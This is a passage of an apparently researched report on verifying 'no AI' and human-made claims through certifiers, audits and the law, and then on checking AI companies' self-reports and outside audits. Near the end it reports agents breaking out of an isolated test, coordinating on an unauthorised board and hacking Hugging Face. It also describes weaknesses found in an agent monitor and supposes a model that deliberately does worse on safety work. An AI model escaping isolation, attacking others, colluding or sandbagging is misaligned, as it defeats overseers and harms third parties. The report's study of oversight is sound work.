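| Musical Form Institute | The artist, after two free submissions | An artist who fails may not return |
| Authors Guild | Non-members, per title | It also represents many of the authors it certifies |
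| Master Book Builders | The author, as a client | It would be failing a book it had worked on |

None of these certifiers appears to have an outside body choose its inspectors or repeat a sample of its checks. The Musical Form Institute comes closest to independence in how it is paid, because its fee doesn't depend on the result, but it would still lose later fees if artists found it too strict. Press Gazette is even less independent, because it has a stake in its own verifier.

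Certifiers probably face more pressure to be lenient with larger customers. Duflo and colleagues cite research on credit ratings that compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the first agency had more business at stake. Similarly, a certifier would lose far more revenue if a publisher with 300 titles left than if one novelist did. A publisher that fails one review can also apply to one of the many rival labels.

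Several labels could solve part of this problem by sharing a body that assigns inspectors. Sport is moving toward a similar arrangement. Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a WADA working group recommended that an independent body choose which athletes to test at major events and manage the results, instead of the host country's anti-doping agency. The Olympics already do this. WADA's president said the change would protect events from allegations of bias, "whether justified or not". Labels need the same protection, because even an honest certifier will struggle to convince sceptics while its customers choose and pay it.

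### Would audits price out small makers?

A strict audit could cost more than a small maker earns. Suppose a one-day inspection costs $500. The median game with reviews on Steam had earned an estimated $300, so if every work had to pass an inspection, only big companies could afford the label, even though a person working alone often has the best claim to it.

Sampling makes an audit much cheaper. If a label covers 5,000 books and inspects 60 of them a year, the inspections cost $30,000, or $6 per book covered. If inspections catch half of breaches, doubling the sample to 120 would lower the upper limit on the breach rate to about 5% and raise the cost to $12 per book covered.

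Those 60 inspections would do little to deter cheating, though. An author who cheated would face a 1.2% chance of inspection and a 0.6% chance of getting caught. To raise the chance of getting caught to the 22% that kept a firm honest without a penalty in the earlier example, the label would have to inspect 2,200 books a year, at a cost of $1.1 million, or $220 per labeled book. A label can therefore afford to find out how often its small makers cheat, but it probably can't afford enough inspections to deter each of them. It could inspect big publishers more often, since they can pay more and their promises cover more people's work.

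Organic certification makes some allowances for small producers. American farms that sell no more than $5,000 worth of organic food a year don't need to be certified, though they must still follow the rules. Small growers can also form a group that checks all its members, and an outside certifier inspects only some of them. A writers' union could do the same by collecting drafts from its members and letting an outside auditor examine a random sample. A sales exemption would work less well, because it would excuse a large share of game developers and probably most self-published authors.

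An audit also takes up a small maker's time. A novelist whose book is sampled might spend two days finding old files and answering questions, and the pool could pay her for that time. Some makers will still refuse to show a stranger their drafts, for good reasons. A label could give them a mark for signed promises and use a visibly different one for works that are open to inspection, so that buyers can tell the two apart.

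## What can the law do about a false human-made claim?

No court or regulator in the United States or Britain appears to have ruled on a false "no AI" claim, and no settlement seems to be public. A claimant would have to rely on general laws about advertising, contracts and trademarks. Some of the penalties under these laws are large enough to deter a firm from lying even when it is unlikely to get caught, but someone has to show that the firm used AI.

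| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (US) | The Federal Trade Commission | A claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, sometimes money |
| Lanham Act (US) | A competitor | A false or misleading advertisement that matters to buyers and harms the competitor | An order to stop, damages, the advertiser's profits |
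| Consumer law (UK and EU) | Mainly public authorities | A claim likely to mislead average consumers and affect what they buy | An order to stop, fines |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | An untrue promise in the contract | Cancellation, repayment, damages |
| Certification mark | The mark's owner | Use of the mark without a licence or against its terms | An order to stop, damages, the user's profits |

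### American advertising law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that a firm meant to deceive anyone. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) counts 13 FTC actions over "AI washing", in which companies allegedly made deceptive claims about what their AI could do. The same law would apply to a studio that did the reverse and hid its AI use.

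The FTC can stop a false claim more easily than it can make the firm pay for it. Workado, which had advertised its AI detector as 98% accurate, had to notify customers and accept monitoring but paid no fine, according to the law firm Benesch. If a firm hasn't broken a specific rule or statute, the FTC must win a final order in its own administrative proceedings and then sue for money in a federal court, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. In a case about TurboTax, a tax program advertised as free, an appeals court ruled that the FTC can't use those proceedings for false advertising. The ruling binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but Simpson Thacher expects other companies to raise the same objection (*The Ad Standard Monthly Update April 2026*, 2026).

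Older cases are an unreliable guide to what a false claim would cost a firm today. In 2019 Truly Organic, which sold bath and beauty products, paid $1.76 million to settle FTC charges that it had falsely advertised them as "100% organic". Two years later the Supreme Court ruled out the quicker method the FTC had used to get refunds in such cases.

The Lanham Act lets competitors sue over false advertising. If a claim is literally false, they don't need a survey to show that it deceived buyers, and a judge can halt the advertising before the trial. Precise claims are therefore easier to challenge. "No generative AI was used" is false if anybody used it, while "This show was made by humans", the line in the credits of *Pluribus*, would be much easier to defend.

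The falsehood also has to matter to buyers, so a competitor would not win by showing that someone working on *Heretic* had used a chatbot to polish an email to a caterer, even though the film's credit technically rules that out. A closing credit might not count as advertising, because the audience reads it after paying, but a stamp on a poster would. The competitor must also show harm to its own business, which would be hard for a novelist who competes with thousands of others.

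American customers can sue under state consumer laws, usually as a group. Apple faced eight such lawsuits, later combined into one, for advertising AI features on the iPhone 16 as "available now" when they weren't, according to Advertising Week's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*. Troutman Pepper Locke puts the class action at $250 million. Few books would cause losses large enough to justify a lawsuit. If 10,000 readers each paid $2 too much for a novel, their combined loss would be $20,000, and a lawsuit can easily cost $100,000 or more. The readers would also have to show that the label raised the price, which Abel and Johnson's experiment gives some reason to doubt.

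Courts may also read "human-made" loosely. In 2015 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit over Maker's Mark bourbon, which is sold as "handmade", because no reasonable buyer would think people made it without machinery. A judge in California let a similar suit over Tito's Handmade Vodka go ahead. A publisher accused of using AI to tidy sentences could argue that nobody expects a human-made book to be free of software. That argument would be much weaker if the book carried a label whose published rules prohibited using AI that way.

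### Who has to produce the evidence in Britain and Europe?

The closest British decision concerns an online shop that advertised boots as handmade by "Henry" in a workshop he was closing after 30 years. The pictures of him appeared to be AI-generated, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the advertising industry's self-regulator, understood that he wasn't a real person. ASA's *Person(s) unknown* records that the seller never answered its questions. The ASA ruled the claims misleading because it had seen no evidence for them, so it didn't have to find the factory that made the boots.

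The ASA can't fine anyone and could only tell the seller not to run the advertisements again. The Competition and Markets Authority has much stronger powers. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide consumer cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

In the EU, national courts and authorities can require a trader to support a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. EU law also bans showing a quality mark without permission. A 2024 directive, due to apply from 27 September 2026, adds a requirement for labels that promote a product's environmental or social characteristics. Unless a public authority set up the label, an independent third party must monitor whether products meet the label's standard. It is debatable whether human authorship is a social characteristic. If it is, a label that rests only on signatures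 would be illegal in the EU.

The American advertising industry's self-regulator, the National Advertising Division (NAD), also asks advertisers for evidence. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* describes a case in which NAD asked whether a baby monitor was really "AI-powered" and decided that the maker could support the phrase. An AI-free claim is harder to support, because the maker has to account for how people made the product as well as what is in it. NAD's decisions have no legal force, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that they create a public record that regulators and claimants' lawyers can use.

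### Contracts

A reader usually can't enforce the warranty that a novelist gave her publisher, because the reader wasn't a party to the contract. A British reader could ask the shop for a refund if the book didn't match its description, but that is a lot of trouble to recover the price of a paperback.

The publisher has a stronger claim because, unless the contract says otherwise, it usually doesn't have to show that the author knew the warranty was false. An author whose editor secretly used a chatbot could therefore have to repay her advance. She could try to recover the money from the editor, but her case would be much stronger if the editor had promised in writing not to use AI. A studio is in the same position with its contractors.

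Whoever received the false statement is often best placed to act on it. Sandfall told the organisers of the Indie Game Awards, not its customers, that it had used no generative AI. The organisers took back both awards within two days of its admission, without going to court.

### Can a certification mark rest on signatures?

The owner of an American certification mark must control how others use it. If the owner doesn't, the FTC or anyone who believes the mark harms them can ask the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the registration. The Authors Guild acknowledges that it must enforce its mark to keep it.

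The owner of a certification mark can also lose its registration by selling the goods it certifies, so a company like Master Book Builders, which certifies books it has produced for clients, probably could not use one. An owner can also lose its registration by refusing to certify makers who meet the standard. An American scheme open only to members of a writers' union would run that risk, which the Guild avoids by accepting non-members.

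In a 1990 case about Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical and other products, an appeals court held that the owner of a certification mark must take reasonable steps to keep the public from being misled. The law doesn't expect the owner to prevent every misuse. Underwriters Laboratories kept its mark, but it had inspectors who visited factories, whereas the Guild relies on a licence, identity checks, a public register and complaints.

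No court appears to have decided whether that is enough for a claim buyers can't check. The Guild can defend itself by pointing to the lack of a reliable test, but that defence weakens as detectors improve.

Cancellation would make it harder for the Guild to stop others from using the name, because "human authored" is also an ordinary description of a book. It wouldn't make any certificate false or take a book off sale.

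The Authors Guild can act against an author who breaks the licence for its human-authorship mark, but some breaches are far easier to prove than others. Measuring the mark is enough to prove that an author displayed it more than an inch wide, which the Guild forbids, while proving that a chatbot wrote a chapter could take a lawsuit.

### The statement to the Copyright Office

Many American authors make a second statement about AI when they or their publishers register the copyright. The application must exclude any AI-generated text that is more than de minimis, and the applicant certifies that the answers are correct. Authors own their copyright without registering it, but they generally have to register an American work before they can sue someone for copying it.

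Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact in a copyright application is a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500. The novelist faces a larger risk if she later sues a pirate for copying her book. The pirate can try to have the registration set aside by showing that she knew AI had written part of the book and that the Copyright Office would have refused the application if it had known. A pirate facing heavy damages has much more reason than most readers to check her drafts for evidence of AI use.

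The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that incorrect information doesn't invalidate a registration unless the applicant knew it was wrong, whether the mistake was about the facts or the law. A publisher that fills in the form without knowing about the chatbot is therefore fairly safe.

The Copyright Office has acted on undisclosed AI use at least once. In 2023 it cancelled the registration of Kris Kashtanova's comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and issued a narrower one that excluded the images, which came from the image generator Midjourney. The office had learned about Midjourney from Kashtanova's own social media posts. Kashtanova had not, however, promised readers an AI-free comic.

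### What does a missing AI label mean now?

If the law required a label on all AI-generated work, an unlabelled novel would amount to a claim that a person wrote it. Leaving off the label could then mislead buyers even if the publisher had promised nothing. Current laws cover much less than that:

| Rule | Start date | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on sale | Generated text, images, sound and video | Standard editing, source code, files used only during production |
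| EU, visible labels | 2 August 2026 | Deepfakes and text that informs the public | Most fiction, and text that a person has reviewed and taken responsibility for |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Generated text, images, sound and video online | Visible labels on some files, if the user agrees to add them |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, sound and video from large AI services | Text |
| New York | 9 June 2026 | Artificial performers in advertisements | Advertisements for films and games that use the performer in the same way |

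Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, and businesses that use those systems to add visible labels. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. A March draft of the code had separate icons for fully AI-generated and AI-modified content, but Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, points out that the draft did not settle the threshold for needing a label.

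Buyers learn little about creative work from the visible labels. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label. Neither do generated forests and castles in a video game, or footage of real actors against a generated city. A film with a digital copy of a dead actor does need a disclosure, but the makers can place it where it won't spoil the film.

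A firm can also break its own promise without having a duty to label. Under the guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI isn't responsible for labelling the result. But if the company has promised customers that it uses no AI images and the agency uses them, the promise is still false.

A missing label means more in China, where platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and label content that they suspect is AI-generated. An AI service may supply a file without a visible label if the user takes responsibility for adding one, but it must keep a record of this for at least six months. That record could show who received the file.

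The EU's machine-readable marks may become useful evidence too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that AI companies must give people who see the content a way to detect their marks, and that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its Claude models. The rules also fit the stricter book labels quite well. Correcting grammar needs no mark, but changing a text's meaning or style does, which is close to the Guild's rule. A mark could show that a chatbot had rewritten a chapter, but retyping the chapter in the author's own words would probably remove it.

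### The difficulty of proving AI use

In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that the maker more likely than not used AI. A detector's score may not be enough. In the earlier example of 5,000 books, 83% or 48% of flags were right, depending on the breach rate, so the same flag could meet the legal standard or fall short of it.

Chat histories, drafts and invoices are better evidence than a detector's score, but the maker usually holds them. A claimant in an American court can demand them only after filing a complaint that the judge finds plausible, and it isn't clear whether a detector's score would be enough for that.

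Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by asking the advertiser for evidence, as the ASA did with Henry's boots. This is hard on honest makers who kept no records. Regulators can't sensibly demand proof that nobody used AI at any point, but they could expect a studio to have signed statements from its contractors and dated working files. Under the FTC's approach, a studio that advertises a game as AI-free without checking may break the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

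A publisher can deal with the same problem in its contracts by requiring authors to keep dated drafts and hand them over on request. If an author has no drafts, the publisher can show a breach without proving that she used AI.

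## What does this teach about AI companies' reports of their own AI use?

AI companies also make claims about AI use that outsiders struggle to check. They publish figures on how much of their work AI does, such as the share of their code it writes. They have begun to promise not to use AI in certain ways, such as using a new model to help build its successor. They also report on their own models' behavior, including misbehavior. Each of these statements is a *lab self-report* unless someone outside the company has checked it, and it deserves about as much trust as an author's signature on a human-made label.

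An AI company's motives are harder to infer than an author's. An author who lies to get a human-made label always understates their AI use. An AI company benefits from reporting a high figure when it is selling coding tools, and from reporting a low one when a high figure would suggest it needs stricter safeguards.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Google's parent company, Alphabet, says AI generates half of Google's new code. That share doesn't show how much AI has sped up the work. Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 50 and accepts 50 from AI, the share is 50% and she produces no more than before. If she still writes 100 and accepts another 100 from AI, the share is also 50%, but her output has doubled. The claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that models write "most of the code at major AI companies"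 doesn't show the speedup either.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also reports that its programmers added eight times as much code per person per day to the company's shared programs in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

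Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to work out how much more research each person was getting done. Let *M* be the growth in code output and *β* the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If AI hasn't sped up anything else they do, a standard economic model puts the growth in research per person at

M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the result is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 under a wide range of assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work.

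But AI may also write longer programs to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. At Kwa's central value of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold, and the gain in research per person falls to about 2.1-fold. Some of the extra code may be barely useful, such as a program that draws a diagram of every task in a project. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5-fold, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

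Research also depends on computing power, which doesn't grow just because people write code faster. Under a formula that Kwa takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would make the company's overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast, even if the company produced eight times as much code.

Anthropic also surveyed its staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. Programmers can be poor judges of their own speed. In METR's trial, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but that doesn't make people better at estimating their own speed.

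Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a different staff survey to support its conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because its own tests of the model supported it.

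### Just under two

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic treats a doubling as an early warning that AI may be starting to automate AI research.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was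 low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On tasks with clear answers, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

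| Speed-up at Anthropic | Who estimated it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Anthropic | Lines of code per person per day |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff | Their own output, as they judge it |
| About 2.5 times | Kwa | Research per person |
| Less than 2 times | Anthropic, in public | Overall pace of research, due to AI |
| About 2 times | METR | Improvement on benchmarks, from all causes |

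METR's estimate includes causes other than AI, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplied about 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold of two. Both numbers in that calculation are uncertain enough that the answer could easily be above two. A company that produces the figure itself and has to act when it reaches two has an obvious reason to report one just below that.

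### A promise that the new model won't help

The closest thing to a no-AI label at an AI company is a proposed limit on using AI models to build better ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would make companies wait before using a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version voluntarily.

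| What a checker would ask | Novel with the Guild's mark | Anthropic's 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as help from AI? | AI text beyond small corrections | "Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" |
| Whose use counts? | Anyone's, if AI text ends up in the book | Anthropic's |
| What record exists? | Drafts, if the author kept them | Logs of requests to the model, and settings for who can use it |
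| Who holds the record? | The author | Anthropic |
| Who inspects it? | Usually nobody | Perhaps METR, if Anthropic shows it the logs |

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports the wording of Anthropic's promise. The promise depends on what the research is for, which is often unclear. If the new model fixes a fault in software that runs both safety and capabilities experiments, it has helped with both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety research or as a product improvement. The Authors Guild had similar trouble with outlining, where the same chatbot session could be harmless brainstorming or the source of the plot.

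Amodei's proposed law has the opposite problem, because it would forbid too much if read literally. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Among the "mundane and unremarkable" ways AI already helps build AI, Amodei lists writing code to filter data. But better-filtered data can make the next model more capable, so a strict inspector would have to count writing that code as a breach. A workable law would need a list of permitted uses, like the one in the Guild's FAQ, and companies would argue over what to include.

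It also isn't clear which models would have to wait. Amodei's proposal covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic's promise covers one that "advances the frontier". AI companies often release a series of small upgrades, so somebody has to decide when an upgrade is large enough to require a wait, and under the voluntary promise Anthropic makes that decision.

The promise covers what Anthropic does with the model. If Anthropic sold the model during those 14 days, a customer that builds its own AI could apparently use it for capabilities research without breaking the promise. The proposed law would cover any use, so a company that released a model early would have to control what its customers did with it, which would be much harder than controlling its own staff.

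Accidental breaches are also likely. Companies run a lot of research through automated systems, and one that always selects the newest model would break the promise without anybody deciding to. UK Games Expo broke its own rule in much the same way, when a designer used a filter by accident.

### How much would the wait achieve?

Checking compliance with a rule is hardly worthwhile if the rule has no effect. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively, if companies kept it up throughout.

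In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model by the same forecasting group to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days.

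These forecasts also suggest that companies would be strongly tempted to cheat. In a race between companies, a few weeks' lead could be worth billions of dollars, and it is worth most when the new model is much better than the old one. The voluntary promise carries no fine, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. In the earlier condition for honesty, *s* is large and *F* is zero, so honesty depends almost entirely on the chance of detection and the value of being trusted.

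A law could add a penalty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval that Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, so that a company that obeyed an AI law could still have to pay for harm it caused by carelessness. But liability helps only if someone can show what the company did.

Lifland supports the wait but would like it to be longer, and he also favours capping the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. Computing power can be counted, so an inspector could check this cap more easily than a limit on AI help, which has no countable units, as the trouble with setting a percentage limit for novels showed. The inspector would still have to decide which computing counts as research.

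### Better records than a novelist's

An AI company could prove that it kept such a promise far more convincingly than a novelist could. Nobody can block a novelist's access to every chatbot for the two years it takes her to write a book. But an AI company's staff normally reach a new model through the company's own servers, which can record the time, account, request and answer. The company could also block the capabilities researchers' accounts for 14 days and show an inspector the settings.

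Inspectors would depend on these records because testing the finished product wouldn't help. A detector can sometimes recognise a chatbot's sentences in a novel, but inspectors can't tell from a finished AI model which earlier model wrote its training code.

It would also be easier for an inspector to check that accounts are blocked than to check what requests contain. Suppose staff send the new model a million requests in two weeks, and an inspector reads 300 at random and finds none about capabilities research. By the rule of three, such requests probably make up less than 1% of the total, but that could still be nearly 10,000 requests, and a few good ideas among them could matter more than all the rest.

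The weakness is that the company decides what its logs record, how long to keep them and who may read them. Some methods for authors' drafts would work here too. The company could send an outside body a hash of its logs every night, which would reveal any later change. An inspector with an employee's access could also send the new model a few requests and check that they appear in the logs. Like planting breaches among a label's books, this would show how complete the logs are.

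Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how much this control matters. METR planned to check how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Verifying a waiting period would require similar information. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. This limit matters because a promise about the first 14 days after training will often concern an unreleased model.

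Besides logs, a company's employees can provide evidence. Dozens or hundreds of them would know how it used a new model, whereas a novelist may be the only witness to how she wrote her book. An employee could mention that use in an interview, as the editor of *The Brutalist* did about voice software. Anthropic has a policy on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting staff who report them. The 14-day promise would be more believable if the policy clearly protected staff who report breaches of that promise too.

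### When a company's own model misbehaves

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test in isolation from one another. OpenAI published its own account of the incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research also investigated, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

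METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a several-day attack that agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. InfoQ reports that roughly 700 agents worked together this way to pursue goals none could have achieved alone.

One close reader found OpenAI's account less revealing. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) credits OpenAI with one important new fact and some sensible plans for preventing a repeat, but complains of "a distinct lack of self-reflection" and finds METR's report far more alarming. This is one blogger's reaction, and he had expected such trouble for years. Still, an outsider is freer to dwell on what went wrong than a company explaining its own accident, which has good reason to focus on repairs.

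Bot Mutiny reports on a second investigation, in which outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this, so the claim remains a self-report.

OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about the break-in, because Hugging Face was the victim. A company could more easily keep quiet about a model that misbehaves only in its internal work. For example, a model might do worse work on safety research than on capabilities research without any obvious sign. Staff could test for this by giving it matched coding tasks and changing only the stated purpose. If it completed 20% of the graded items when the tasks were described as capabilities research but 10% when they were described as safety research, the company would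 have a serious problem that no customer had seen.

An outsider with access to the model could run the same comparison, but would need a reason to try it. They would also need about 200 graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 20%, or more if items within a task tend to succeed or fail together.

The company's own monitoring might miss the behaviour too. A report based only on what the monitors flagged would then understate how often it occurred, much as ICML's hidden phrases caught far fewer reviewers than later admitted using AI.

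If the company published such a result, readers could believe it as readily as they believe a game studio's AI disclosure. But the result would make the model look worse than a rival's model that nobody had tested this way. If customers and regulators punish the company that ran the comparison, other companies will have less reason to run one. Requiring every company to run the same comparison and publish the result would remove that disadvantage.

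Readers also can't tell what the companies have left out. Amodei acknowledged this in September about Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). A longer report would not have solved this problem, and Amodei was arguing for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

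### Did AI companies keep their earlier promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that these didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored how well the 16 companies that eventually signed had kept their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

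Those scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. A company that guarded its models well but said nothing about it would score zero, the same as a company that did nothing. A careful company might also prefer not to discuss its security. The average of 53% therefore means that an outsider could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, not that they kept only about half of their promises.

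A promise about computing power was just as hard to check. Also in July 2023, OpenAI pledged to give a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on how to control AI much smarter than people. The following May, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything like that amount, citing people familiar with its work. Only OpenAI had the records, so the public learned about the shortfall from insiders.

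Companies can also change a promise instead of breaking it. Three new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for preventing catastrophes, took effect in the ten weeks from 29 April to 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the changes may be improvements, but a company that can rewrite its rules at will has little need to break them. Anthropic does publish the old versions with the changes marked, which is better than the Authors Guild's approach of changing the terms without changing the mark on the cover.

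Anthropic also certifies its own progress. In February 2026 it set a goal of being able, by 1 January 2027, to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. The company ran the comparison and declared success itself, but it had stated in advance what would count as success, so an auditor would have a definite test to repeat.

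### Who will choose the outside auditors?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and have until 31 December 2026 to do so, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did when they got flattering reports.

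The commitments are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies don't have to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standard to apply for its first month. An independent committee of each company's board is then supposed to meet to review compliance, but the companies have promised only to "aim" to do so by the end of January.

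What the auditors may see is still undecided. In September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should have access to or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what to expect. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. But METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. Otherwise, readers might have taken the report for a full account.

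They still have to trust METR's judgment, much as readers of Thélyson Orélien had to trust his publisher about metadata it wouldn't describe. METR at least published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Another solution would be to let a second evaluator read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it reached the same conclusion.

Access has improved since METR began that assessment. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools, but kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says in the same article that expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Repeatable tests would let a second evaluator find out if the first had been careless or lenient.

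METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, only free use of the company's models, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The rule is sensible but will be hard to keep if the company being evaluated is also one of the field's main funders.

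Cost is much less of an obstacle here than it is for books and games. METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Anthropic could pay for hundreds of such assessments with the sum it plans to spend. There are also only a handful of leading AI companies, so inspectors could work permanently at each one instead of sampling a few.

Few evaluators are both expert and independent. Even an unpaid evaluator can have a conflict of interest. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

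Amodei's proposed law would address part of this by requiring companies to admit evaluators and having government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. An agency could go further by choosing each company's evaluator and paying it from a fund that all the companies pay into. But it couldn't assign evaluators at random from a long list, as the researchers in Gujarat did, until there are many more people who can do the work and aren't hoping to be hired by the companies they inspect.
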